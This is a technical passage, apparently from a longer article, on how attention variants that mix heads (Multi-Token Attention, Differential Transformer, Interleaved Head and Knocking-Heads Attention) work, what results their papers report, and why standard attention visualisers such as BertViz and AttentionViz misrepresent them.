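AttentionViz would instead need to extend the joined vectors from the two-head example. These can represent DCMHA's logits exactly if they include every source head twice, once for the coefficients that depend on the query and once for those that depend on the key. With 12 heads of 64 numbers each, every point would have 1,536 numbers. The key coefficients also differ between resulting heads, so each resulting head would need its own set of key points, and a single plot with shared keys would no longer be possible.

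Anyone who wants to try these displays can start from Caiyun-AI's *DCPythia-6.9B* on Hugging Face, which includes the trained weights and the model's code. Recording the factors and gates for 2,048 tokens would produce about 655,000 numbers per Compose function, which a browser can handle for a few layers at a time.

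## Multi-Token Attention: plotting small mixing kernels

DCMHA computes a separate mixing matrix for every pair of tokens, which is far too many to plot. Multi-Token Attention, which Golovneva and colleagues published in April 2025 and revised in July, uses mixing coefficients that stay fixed after training and fit in tables small enough to print. It mixes heads and also the scores of neighbouring tokens within a head.

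### Two convolutions and a normalisation

A convolution replaces each number in a grid with a weighted sum of the numbers around it. The weights form a small table called a kernel, which is the same at every position in the grid. Multi-Token Attention applies one to the logits of each head:

$$L'_{st}=\sum_{a=0}^{c_q-1}\;\sum_{b=-\lfloor c_k/2\rfloor}^{\lceil c_k/2\rceil-1}\theta_{ab}\,L_{s-a,\,t-b}.$$

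Here $a$ counts tokens back from the query and $b$ counts steps along the keys in either direction. Each head has its own kernel $\theta$. In the language models, $c_q=6$ and $c_k=11$, so each mixed logit combines up to 66 ordinary logits from the current query and the five before it. To keep later tokens from affecting the result, the code sets masked logits to 0 before the convolution and to $-\infty$ after it.

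The second convolution mixes heads. It divides a layer's heads into groups, and for a group of two it computes

$$A'_1=w_{11}A_1+w_{12}A_2,\qquad A'_2=w_{21}A_1+w_{22}A_2.$$

This is weight mixing with a two-by-two matrix for each pair of heads. Each convolution can come before or after the softmax. In the April models, as above, the key-query convolution came before it and the head convolution after.

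Group normalisation then rescales each head's result separately. If $z$ is what a resulting head produces at one position, a vector of $d$ numbers, the layer passes on

$$\bar z=g\,\frac{z}{\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_c z_c^2}},$$

leaving aside learned weights for the components. In April the factor $g$ depended on the layer's depth. The July version uses a learned gate instead, which can switch a head off.

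According to the Hugging Face post on Differential Transformer V2, if the value vectors are uncorrelated and a head spreads its attention evenly over 8,192 tokens, its output is about 90 times smaller than that of a head attending to one token. The normalisation then magnifies the smaller output by that factor, so a row that looks faint everywhere in a heatmap can contribute as much to the model as a row with one bright cell.

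### What a line between two tokens no longer means

In a standard head, a strong line from one token to another means the first token's query matched the second token's key better than it matched other keys. This interpretation no longer holds when the head uses a key-query convolution.

Take the question "Where did Alice see the rabbit" and the sentence "Alice saw the white rabbit under the tree", with one token per word. Golovneva and colleagues note that a kernel covering four queries and five keys is large enough to combine the two matches. For the query at "rabbit", though, only one key position lies within two steps of both "Alice" and "rabbit" in the sentence, and that is the word "the" between them:

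$$L'_{\text{rabbit},\,\text{the}}=\theta_{0,-2}\,L_{\text{rabbit},\,\text{rabbit}}+\theta_{3,2}\,L_{\text{Alice},\,\text{Alice}}.$$

Suppose both matches have a logit of 2 and all other logits are 0, and that these two coefficients are 1 and the rest are 0. Then "the" gets a mixed logit of 4 and the other seven words get 0. If the sentence's eight words are the only keys, "the" receives 89% of the attention. BertViz would draw a bold line from "rabbit" to "the", but its neuron view, if someone adapted it to the model, would show a query and a key whose dot product is 0.

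The line still correctly shows what information moves, because the layer multiplies the value vector of "the" by 0.89, but it no longer shows which tokens matched. With the wider kernels used in the language models, several positions can have both words within the kernel's range, and the learned kernel weights determine which position is strongest. A reader needs the kernel to trace the line back to the matches that produced it.

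AttentionViz has the same problem, since the query for "rabbit" and the key for "the" needn't lie close together. Its shift of the keys is also no longer harmless. Adding the same vector to every key still adds a constant to most of a row's mixed logits, but the added amount differs near the start of the text, where part of the kernel falls outside the grid. The affected positions include the first token, where attention sinks usually form.

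### Letters, perplexity and needles

Golovneva and colleagues began with a task whose input is up to 50 blocks of random letters followed by two question letters. The model must find the one block that contains both question letters and output the whole block, its first letter or its last letter, depending on the version of the task. They trained small models with 4 layers and 2 heads on a million such sequences, three times for each setting.

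| Error rate | All letters | First letter | Last letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, blocks of 5 | 51.6% ± 43.1 | 78.2% ± 1.5 | 1.3% ± 0.4 |
| Standard, blocks of 8 | 31.2% ± 50.3 | 28.9% ± 24.9 | 58.4% ± 46.8 |
| Multi-Token Attention, blocks of 5 | 0.1% ± 0.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Multi-Token Attention, blocks of 8 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The spreads suggest that standard attention can solve the task but often fails to learn it. For example, one run with an error of about 90% and two with about 2% would produce the 31.2% ± 50.3. The toy models used no head convolution, so their success is evidence only for mixing neighbouring tokens, not heads.

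The larger test used language models with 880 million parameters, trained on 105 billion tokens. All 24 layers had head convolutions, and every fourth layer also had a key-query convolution. The table gives average perplexity on held-out text (lower is better), as reported in both versions of the paper.

| Model | April 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 11.25 | 11.25 |
| Differential Transformer | 11.14 | 11.15 |
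| Talking-heads attention | not included | 11.04 |
| Multi-Token Attention | 11.09 | 10.91 |

The July figures are averages of two training runs that differed very little, so the ranking is probably not due to chance. But talking-heads attention, then five years old, did better in July than Multi-Token Attention had in April.

The April ablations suggest that head mixing produced most of the gain. With the key-query convolution and normalisation but no head convolution, perplexity was 11.23, barely below the baseline. Adding the head convolution lowered it to 11.09, and then removing the normalisation raised it to 11.16. Perplexity was 11.10 with both convolutions before the softmax and 11.11 with both after it, so their placement barely affected perplexity, although it changes what a heatmap can show.

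For multi-needle retrieval, the researchers hid several sentences such as "The magic number of San Francisco is 8" in a long text and asked for one city's number. Each setting had 500 samples, with the needles at different depths. Multi-Token Attention retrieved more than the other designs at every number of needles and at both text lengths, 2,000 and 4,000 tokens. In some of the April settings, however, the version without group normalisation retrieved more than the version with it despite having worse perplexity, so average perplexity is an unreliable guide to which version retrieves best. The test also suits the design, because the needles share a fixed wording and a kernel can detect a sequence of words.

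The improvement came with slower training and higher memory use. The July code trained at 5,700 tokens per second, compared with 14,600 for talking-heads attention and 54,300 for the standard model, and used more than four times the standard model's memory. Golovneva and colleagues hadn't optimised it, and existing fused kernels don't support the design.

### A kernel beside its attention map

Many of the trained key-query kernels stayed close to the identity, with a coefficient near 1 for the current query and key and near 0 elsewhere. A head with such a kernel works almost like a standard attention head. Other kernels had a clear structure. Some raised the attention on a key that earlier queries also attended to, and some picked out the first or last in a run of strongly attended keys.

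The most instructive plot shows a kernel with a diagonal stripe next to the attention map it produces in the needle test. If the coefficients on the diagonal are 1 and the rest are 0, the formula becomes

$$L'_{st}=\sum_{a=0}^{5}L_{s-a,\,t-a},$$

which adds up the matches between the last six query tokens and six consecutive keys. Suppose the prompt ends with "magic number of San Francisco is", each word is one token, and matching words have a logit of 1 and other pairs 0. At the "is" of the San Francisco needle, all six words match and the mixed logit is 6. At the "is" of a New York needle, only "magic", "number", "of" and "is" match, and it is 4. After the softmax, the San Francisco needle gets $e^2\approx7.4$ times as much weight there. An ordinary head that only matches "is" with "is" would rank the two needles equally.

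In the published map, the strongest attention falls on the needle with the right city. On its own, the map would look much the same if an ordinary head had found that sentence using information from earlier layers. The kernel alone shows that the head gives more attention to matching sequences, but not whether the text contains any or which one gets the most. Together, the map and kernel link a rule the head can apply to a place where it seems to have applied it. Shazeer and colleagues plotted only coefficients, and BertViz draws only attention.

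The pair omits the logits before the convolution. With those, a reader could check whether the strong attention comes from a row of separate word matches or from one very large logit. Replacing this kernel with the identity and repeating the retrieval test would show whether the model depends on it. The researchers also picked this example from many kernels and left the meaning of most of the others for later work.

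Key-query kernels avoid two problems that made the talking-heads heatmaps hard to read. All the coefficients in a kernel multiply logits from the same head, so a coefficient of twice the magnitude contributes twice as much for equal logits. Golovneva and colleagues also found that training worked best when the kernels started as the identity. A diagonal stripe in a trained kernel must therefore come from training, whereas a dense talking-heads matrix might have been dense before training.

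Starting from the identity also allows the kernels to be added to a finished model, because an identity kernel leaves the model's output unchanged. After further training on 5.3 billion tokens, Llama 3.1 8B reached a perplexity of 8.48 with the added kernels and 8.53 without them. The gain is small, but researchers could use such a model to compare a head's original attention pattern with its pattern after the kernel has moved away from the identity.

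### Pairs of heads

Mixing all 16 heads in a layer takes a matrix of 256 coefficients, while mixing them in pairs takes eight kernels of four coefficients each, 32 in total. The difference matters even more for drawing the patterns. To show how a pair produces one resulting head, a tool must display two source patterns, two coefficients and the result, which fit in one row on the screen. For a group of 16, it would have to display 16 source patterns.

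Two patterns are common in the published two-by-two kernels. One is the identity multiplied by a constant, which does not mix the heads. The other subtracts one head's attention weights from the other's, as in the worked example with Alice and the rabbit, where standard drawings lost the negative weights.

Without group normalisation, the coefficients grow with layer depth. Golovneva and colleagues think this is because the residual stream also grows, so deeper layers need larger outputs to have the same effect. The trend disappears with normalisation. Strong colours in the deeper layers of an unnormalised model therefore don't mean that the heads there mix more.

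The ratio of the two coefficients in a row, such as $w_{12}/w_{11}$, is a better measure of mixing because a common scale factor cancels out. The July paper plots a similar ratio for each layer, but averages it over the pairs of heads, so positive and negative ratios can offset each other. Plotting every pair would be easy with so few numbers.

The July paper's main model mixes heads in groups of 16, and each layer has only 16 heads, so it has as many head-mixing coefficients as talking-heads attention. The easy-to-read two-by-two plots come from a separate model with groups of two, not from the main model, which has the best published results. Several other settings also changed between April and July, so it's impossible to tell how much the larger groups contributed to the lower perplexity.

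### Differential Transformer: one subtraction built in

*Differential Transformer* (2024) computes $A_1-\lambda A_2$, which is equivalent to applying a head kernel with the single row $(1,-\lambda)$. Training can change $\lambda$ but not which heads are paired. The paper's 28-layer model has one $\lambda$ per layer, so 28 numbers specify its mixing.

The Microsoft researchers compare the design to noise-cancelling headphones, because subtracting one attention pattern from the other removes the stray attention they share. They estimate that the model needs about 65% of the parameters or training tokens of a standard transformer to predict text equally well. In 4,000-token texts with six needles, it retrieved two requested numbers with 85% accuracy, compared with 55% for the standard model.

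Normalisation matters more in the differential transformer than in Multi-Token Attention. At 1.4 billion parameters, the standard transformer had a loss of 3.087 and the differential transformer 3.062. Without normalisation, the differential transformer's loss rose to 3.122, worse than the standard model's. Adding normalisation to a standard transformer had almost no effect, so the gain required both the subtraction and the normalisation.

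The paper's attention plots and accompanying table support the idea of noise cancelling less directly than they seem to. They show how much normalised attention goes to the answer and to the irrelevant text around it. When the answer is at the end of the context, the differential model gives 0.40 to the answer and 0.01 to the irrelevant text, compared with 0.09 and 0.49 for the standard model. The paper doesn't explain how it normalises weights that can be negative. If a row has 0.5 on the answer and 0.2 and −0.2 on two irrelevant tokens, dividing by the sum gives the irrelevant tokens a total of 0, because their weights cancel. Dividing the absolute values by their sum gives them 0.44. A figure close to zero may therefore mean that the model ignores the irrelevant text, or that it adds some of it and subtracts the rest.

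Nor do the plots show the two softmax patterns separately. With $\lambda=0.5$ and the weights in the order answer, irrelevant text,

$$(0.5,\,0.5)-0.5\,(0,\,1)=(0.5,\,0),\qquad (1,\,0)-0.5\,(1,\,0)=(0.5,\,0).$$

A plot of the difference is the same in both cases, even though the second pattern cancels a large amount of noise on the left and has none to cancel on the right.

In *Understanding Differential Transformer Unchains Pretrained Self-Attentions*, Kong, Jang and Kwak (2025) examined the two patterns separately, using a model they trained themselves because the original weights weren't public. The patterns were similar overall but differed more on the 5% of tokens with the highest scores. This partly supports the headphone comparison, since subtracting one pattern from the other would remove what they share and keep more of the attention to important tokens.

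Except in the lowest layers, however, the differential model's attention was less sparse than a standard model's, with fewer weights close to zero, and a substantial fraction of its weights were negative. Kong and colleagues drew negative weights in blue and positive weights in red. In one example, the model has to name the person who receives something, and it puts a negative weight on John, the giver. They read this as marking John as irrelevant. But a negative weight subtracts John's value vector rather than leaving it out, which can itself give later layers evidence that the answer isn't John. Setting that weight to zero and checking the model's answer would help to decide between the two readings.

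*Grouped Differential Attention* (2025), a later version, replaces the one-to-one pairs with a noise pattern shared by several heads, so a drawing of the mixing would need several lines from the same source.

Differential Transformer V2 (Ye, Dong and colleagues, January 2026) drops the normalisation because it could destabilise large training runs. It also computes $\lambda$ from the input, separately for each token and head, so the row sums of the subtracted pattern now vary from token to token. Since $\lambda$ depends only on the query token, a heatmap with a row per head and a column per token can show every mixing coefficient in a layer. The two source heads in a pair also share their keys, so an AttentionViz plot could show both sets of queries around a single set of keys.

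## Mixing queries, keys and values: Interleaved Head Attention and Knocking-Heads Attention

Multi-Token Attention and the Differential Transformer combine numbers that the heads have already computed for pairs of tokens. A layer can also mix its heads one step earlier, when each head has only a query, a key and a value for each token. In *Interleaved Head Attention*, Duvvuri, Ekbote and colleagues (2026) introduced an elaborate design of this kind, developed at Meta. They argue that an ordinary layer with $H$ heads can compare tokens in only $H$ ways, which may be too few for a question that needs several facts. To say where the author of *The Hobbit* was born, for example, a model must first find the author and then the birthplace.

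### Pseudo-heads in a longer sequence

The layer first computes the usual queries, keys and values for $H$ heads. Each head $h$ then builds $P$ pseudo-queries for every token, each a combination of all the heads' queries:

$$\tilde Q_{h,p}=\sum_{m=1}^{H}\alpha^Q_{m,h,p}\,Q_m .$$

It builds $P$ pseudo-keys and $P$ pseudo-values in the same way, with separate coefficients. The coefficients are fixed after training, and $P$ typically equals $H$.

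Next, the layer replaces each token with $P$ virtual tokens, one per pseudo-head, so a text of $N$ tokens becomes a sequence of length $NP$. The virtual tokens of the first token come first, then those of the second, and so on. This interleaving gives each virtual token its own position, so rotary position encoding can distinguish them. Each head runs ordinary masked attention over the longer sequence, then combines the $P$ results for each original token into one vector, using a sum weighted by learned coefficients $R_{h,p}$.

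Duvvuri and colleagues count only $4H^2P$ extra parameters per layer, which is 16,384 for 16 heads with $P=16$. This count assumes that the last step also combines results from different heads, as in the paper's formal definition. In the paper's algorithm, each head combines only its own results, which needs slightly fewer parameters. Their test model has 20 heads, so $P=20$ would add 32,000 parameters to the 26 million in a layer's projection matrices.

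Computation is the bigger burden, because a sequence $P$ times as long requires $P^2$ times as many comparisons. To keep total computation comparable to that of ordinary attention, the researchers use a sliding window of $N/(2P^2)$ tokens in four layers out of five. With a context of 8,192 tokens and $P=20$, the window covers only about ten tokens. Every fifth layer attends to the whole text, and the researchers count it as an ordinary attention layer when estimating total computation.

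### What "up to P² patterns" means

Each head compares each of its $P$ pseudo-queries with each of its $P$ pseudo-keys, which gives $P^2$ grids of logits. The paper illustrates the benefit with a task in which a single layer must output the results of moving information 0, 1, 2 and more steps along the links of a graph. In the paper's construction, an ordinary layer needs one head for each number of steps. With pseudo-heads, four queries can stand for 0, 4, 8 and 12 steps and four keys for 0, 1, 2 and 3. Adding the steps for each query and key pair gives every number from 0 to 15, so four heads can replace sixteen.

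This proves that such weights exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The construction leaves out the softmax, encodes one particular graph in the query and key matrices, and gives each head wider value vectors.

The $P^2$ grids are also not fully independent. Each row of the long attention matrix has a single softmax, so the weights on all its pseudo-keys must sum to 1. Ignoring position encoding, every grid of logits in the layer is also a combination of the $H^2$ products $Q_mK_{m'}^\top$. With 16 heads and $P=16$, the layer builds 4,096 grids from 256 such products, compared with the 16 products an ordinary layer uses.

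Two pseudo-heads are enough to compute something that an ordinary layer cannot. Suppose every token in a text has the same vector, and ignore the mask and the positions. An ordinary head then has equal logits throughout each row, so it returns the value vector $v$ whatever its query and key are. Now give a head the pseudo-keys $k$ and $-k$ and the pseudo-values $v$ and $-v$. If the logit for $k$ is $z$, the head returns

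$$\frac{e^{z}-e^{-z}}{e^{z}+e^{-z}}\,v=\tanh(z)\,v,$$

which depends on how well the query matches the key. The opposite signs of the values are essential. The detailed proof in the paper's appendix gives both pseudo-values the same sign, so its head would return $v$ again, but the sketch in the main text uses a difference and works.

### Retrieval and mathematics

The test models have 2.4 billion parameters and were trained on 240 billion tokens. The table shows exact-match scores on RULER, a set of long-text tasks, after further training on long texts. It also shows results on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MATH-500 (500 harder problems) after further training on reasoning examples. On the mathematics tests, each model answered every question 16 times and its most common answer counted.

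| Attention | RULER average | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 35.0% | 48.4% | 15.6% |
| Ordinary, with windows in four layers out of five | 40.6% | 46.9% | 15.0% |
| Talking heads | not given | 49.4% | 18.2% |
| Differential Transformer | 37.2% | 53.5% | 18.0% |
| Interleaved heads | 44.0% | 54.2% | 18.4% |

Interleaved Head Attention has the best score in every column, though some margins are small. On MATH-500, it solves only one more problem than talking-heads attention. On RULER, the ordinary model with sliding windows gains 5.6 points over full attention, so much of the 9-point improvement may come from the windows rather than the mixing.

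For the RULER retrieval task in which the model has to find one key among several, the paper's abstract reports a relative improvement of 10–20% over full attention, but its results section reports 27%, 32% and 112% at 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens. According to its caption, the plot shows the gain over sliding-window attention, which might explain the abstract's lower figure.

### Sixteen rows for every token

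If a layer has 16 heads with $P=16$, uses no window and processes 1,000 tokens, each head's attention matrix is 16,000 by 16,000. BertViz's check on the number of positions would reject it. A user could get past the check by repeating every token label 16 times, but the head view would then try to create 4.1 billion lines.

The rows and columns of this matrix stand for virtual tokens, so familiar shapes are misleading. A stripe just below the main diagonal normally indicates a previous-token head, but here 15 of every 16 cells in that stripe connect two virtual tokens of the same word.

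Sorting the rows and columns by pseudo-head gives 256 blocks of 1,000 by 1,000, each with ordinary token labels. Each block shows how one pseudo-query attends to one set of pseudo-keys. In 120 of the blocks, the diagonal is always empty because the mask prevents a virtual token from attending to later virtual tokens of the same word. A reader could easily mistake this effect of the mask for a head that has learned not to attend to its own position.

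Adding up the 16 blocks that belong to one pseudo-query gives a matrix that looks like an ordinary attention pattern, with one row per token and each row's weights summing to 1. Some plotting programs automatically do something similar when they shrink the unsorted matrix to 1,000 pixels a side by averaging, since each pixel then averages the 256 cells for one pair of tokens. If they keep only every sixteenth row and column instead, they show a single block.

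The sum does not show which pseudo-key received the weight, which matters because each pseudo-key has its own pseudo-value. In the example with identical tokens, $z=0$ splits the attention evenly between $k$ and $-k$, and the head returns zero. With $z=1$, the split is 0.88 to 0.12, and the head returns $0.76v$. The summed pattern gives every token the same weight in both cases.

The sum also hides the source heads. There is an exact way to keep part of that information. Let $A_h[(s,p),(t,r)]$ be the weight from pseudo-query $p$ of token $s$ to pseudo-key $r$ of token $t$. If each head combines only its own results, the total weight that head $h$ places on the value vector of source head $m$ is

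$$E_{h,m}(s,t)=\sum_{p}\sum_{r}R_{h,p}\,\alpha^V_{m,h,r}\,A_h[(s,p),(t,r)].$$

This replaces the 256 blocks with 16 token-by-token grids, one for each source head, which together reproduce the head's output exactly. The entries can be negative, so the grids need a colour scale that distinguishes positive from negative values. They show which source heads' values the head passes on, but not which source heads' queries and keys determined where it attends. To show that, a tool would have to break each logit into up to 256 terms, one for each pair of a source query and a source key.

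Duvvuri and colleagues plot test scores and learning curves but no learned patterns or coefficients. The small models they trained to trace two-step and three-step connections would be a good place to start plotting these. Those models have one layer of 8 heads with $P=8$ and read at most 100 tokens, so each head's matrix has at most 640,000 cells.

### An AttentionViz plot of pseudo-heads

AttentionViz could plot each head's pseudo-queries and pseudo-keys. A sample that normally gives about 10,000 points per head would give about 160,000 with $P=16$. Closeness between a pseudo-query and a pseudo-key would again be a reasonable sign of attention, because nothing mixes the logits after the dot product. The tool's shift would leave the attention weights unchanged as long as it moved all the pseudo-keys in a head by the same vector, but aligning each of the 16 sets of pseudo-keys separately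 would change them.

Colouring the points by pseudo-head would show whether the pseudo-queries match different keys, but not which heads they came from, because a point's position reflects only the combined vector. If AttentionViz plotted the original queries and keys instead, it would show the source heads, but the distance between points would no longer reflect attention.

Mixing removes one obstacle to comparing heads. In an ordinary layer, each head has its own arbitrary coordinates for queries and keys. When a layer adds queries from different heads and matches them with sums of keys, any change of coordinates has to be the same for every head. The original heads share one coordinate system, so one plot could show them all. Nobody has tested whether such a plot would be readable.

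### Knocking-Heads Attention

Despite its name, Knocking-Heads Attention never combines one head's vectors with another's. Zhou and colleagues give all the heads in a layer the same extra matrices, which transform each head's vectors separately:

$$\tilde Q_i=Q_iT^Q,\qquad \tilde K_i=K_iT^K,\qquad \tilde V_i=V_iT^V .$$

The heads affect one another during training because they all contribute to the updates of the shared matrices. But in the finished model, replacing head 3's own matrices with random numbers doesn't change head 5's pattern or result, so by the definition used so far, this layer doesn't mix heads when it runs. Duvvuri and colleagues list it among the methods that mix attention logits or weights, but its equations don't mix either.

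The shared matrices start diagonal and close to the identity, so the heads begin as ordinary heads. With random starting values, the loss settled at a much higher level. After training, developers can multiply each head's projection by the shared matrix, for example $W_i^VT^V$, and store the product. The result is an ordinary attention layer that needs no extra computation.

A second version replaces the value transformation with a small network:

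$$\tilde V_i=2\,\big(V_iW^{\mathrm{up}}\odot\mathrm{sigmoid}(V_iW^{\mathrm{gate}})\big)W^{\mathrm{down}},$$

where $\odot$ multiplies component by component. The gate matrix starts at zero, which makes the sigmoid $\tfrac12$ and its double 1, so this version also begins by leaving the values unchanged. It can't fold into the projections, because the sigmoid is nonlinear. But it acts only on values, so it doesn't alter how a head computes its attention pattern.

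BertViz can therefore draw either version correctly, but it shows none of what the heads share. For the network version, a display that scales attention weights by the length of the value vectors would have to use the transformed values, because the weights multiply those.

The largest test used a model with 6.1 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active for any token, trained on 1 trillion tokens. The network version raised the average score over all tasks from 49.13 to 50.39. Language understanding rose by 4.32 points and code by 3.90, while professional knowledge fell by 0.42. Training also had fewer sudden spikes in the loss.

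It is less clear that sharing between heads produced these gains. In shorter training runs of 75 billion tokens, the network version lowered the loss by 0.024 for a model with four key-value heads. It still lowered the loss by 0.017 for a model with a single key-value head, which had only one set of values and so nothing to share. Most of the benefit in that comparison seems to come from the extra nonlinear step. Zhou and colleagues also suspect that the nonlinearity contributes something beyond sharing.

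The heatmaps of the learned matrices in Knocking-Heads Attention are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The paper takes low values on the diagonal of $T^V$ as a sign of strong sharing between heads, but the rows and columns of $T^V$ stand for components of a value vector, not for heads. Folding $T^V$ into every head's value matrix and replacing it with the identity would also give a perfect diagonal without changing what the model computes. The diagonal shows how far training moved the matrix from its starting point. The plots also clip most weights to between 0 and 1, so a coefficient of −0.5 looks like 0.

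### Why fast kernels still work

Both designs make all their changes to the queries, keys and values before attention begins. A fused kernel such as FlashAttention takes these three sets of vectors as input and works the same way regardless of how the model produced them. For talking-heads attention, a kernel would have to exchange numbers between heads partway through the computation.

The drawback, as usual, is that a fused kernel returns no attention weights. For Knocking-Heads Attention, a user can recompute them from the transformed queries and keys, and a folded model needs no special treatment. For Interleaved Head Attention without a window, storing the weights of one layer in the example above takes 8.2 gigabytes at two bytes per number, compared with 32 megabytes for an ordinary layer. Recomputing only the rows a reader asks for is more practical. One token has 16 pseudo-queries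 in each of the 16 heads, and their rows contain about 4.1 million weights in total, or 8 megabytes.

The user also has to record the vectors after the mixing. Applying a softmax to $Q_mK_m^\top$ with the unmixed vectors gives 16 patterns of 1,000 by 1,000 whose rows sum to 1. BertViz would accept these patterns, but the model never uses them.

### Related designs from 2026

Two other designs from 2026 also leave the attention kernel unchanged. *Explicit Multi-head Attention for Inter-head Interaction in Large Language Models* (Peng, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) proposes combining keys across heads and values across heads, then applying ordinary attention and normalising each head's result. Without the normalisation, the model behaved almost exactly like a standard transformer. This is plausible, because the mixing can then be absorbed into the ordinary key and value projections.

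Peng and colleagues also argue that mixing values is as expressive as mixing attention weights in talking-heads attention. The two-head example contradicts this. With weight mixing, one source pattern can act through a combined matrix of rank up to $2d$, but with value mixing it acts on blended value vectors of $d$ numbers, so the matrix has rank at most $d$. Their result therefore has little bearing on the original talking-heads design.

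The method also halved a model's stored keys and values, by keeping two key-value heads per layer and rebuilding four from them. A visualiser that reads such a model's stored keys would show those of the two stored heads, not the rebuilt keys used to compute attention.

*Virtual Head Attention* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) turns each query head into two by applying two learned matrices, one for each of the layer's two key-value heads. After attention, a second step mixes the heads' results. Both steps are linear, so the finished model can be rewritten as ordinary grouped-query attention.

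Folding allows an unusually clean test of whether the two steps help training. At the 1.7-billion-parameter scale, an ordinary model with 16 query heads and 2 key-value heads averaged 53.09% on eight benchmarks. A Virtual Head model that folds into the same architecture averaged 54.50%. The two steps improved the weights learned in training, even though the finished model no longer contains them separately.

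Ding and colleagues also drew the connections between heads as ribbons running from source heads on the left to resulting heads on the right. The width of each ribbon shows the size of the coefficient. In the five layers they chose, most of the exchange is between heads that share keys and values, with a few links to the other group. One head's contributions are easier to follow in this diagram than in a heatmap. But the widths show absolute values, so adding and subtracting look the same, and the diagram contains no tokens. Drawing it also requires the unfolded weights, because you can't tell from the folded output projection which part of it came from mixing.

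Even with all the coefficients, it may be hard to attribute a result to a particular source head. *Linear Predictability of Attention Heads in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how the query, key and value vectors of different heads relate to one another. If one head's keys are nearly a linear combination of two others', lowering that head's coefficient and raising the other two can produce almost the same pseudo-key. The heatmap of coefficients would then look different, but the attention would hardly change. As of early December 2026, the plots of learned coefficients come from the designers, and no independent interpretability study of these designs seems to have appeared.
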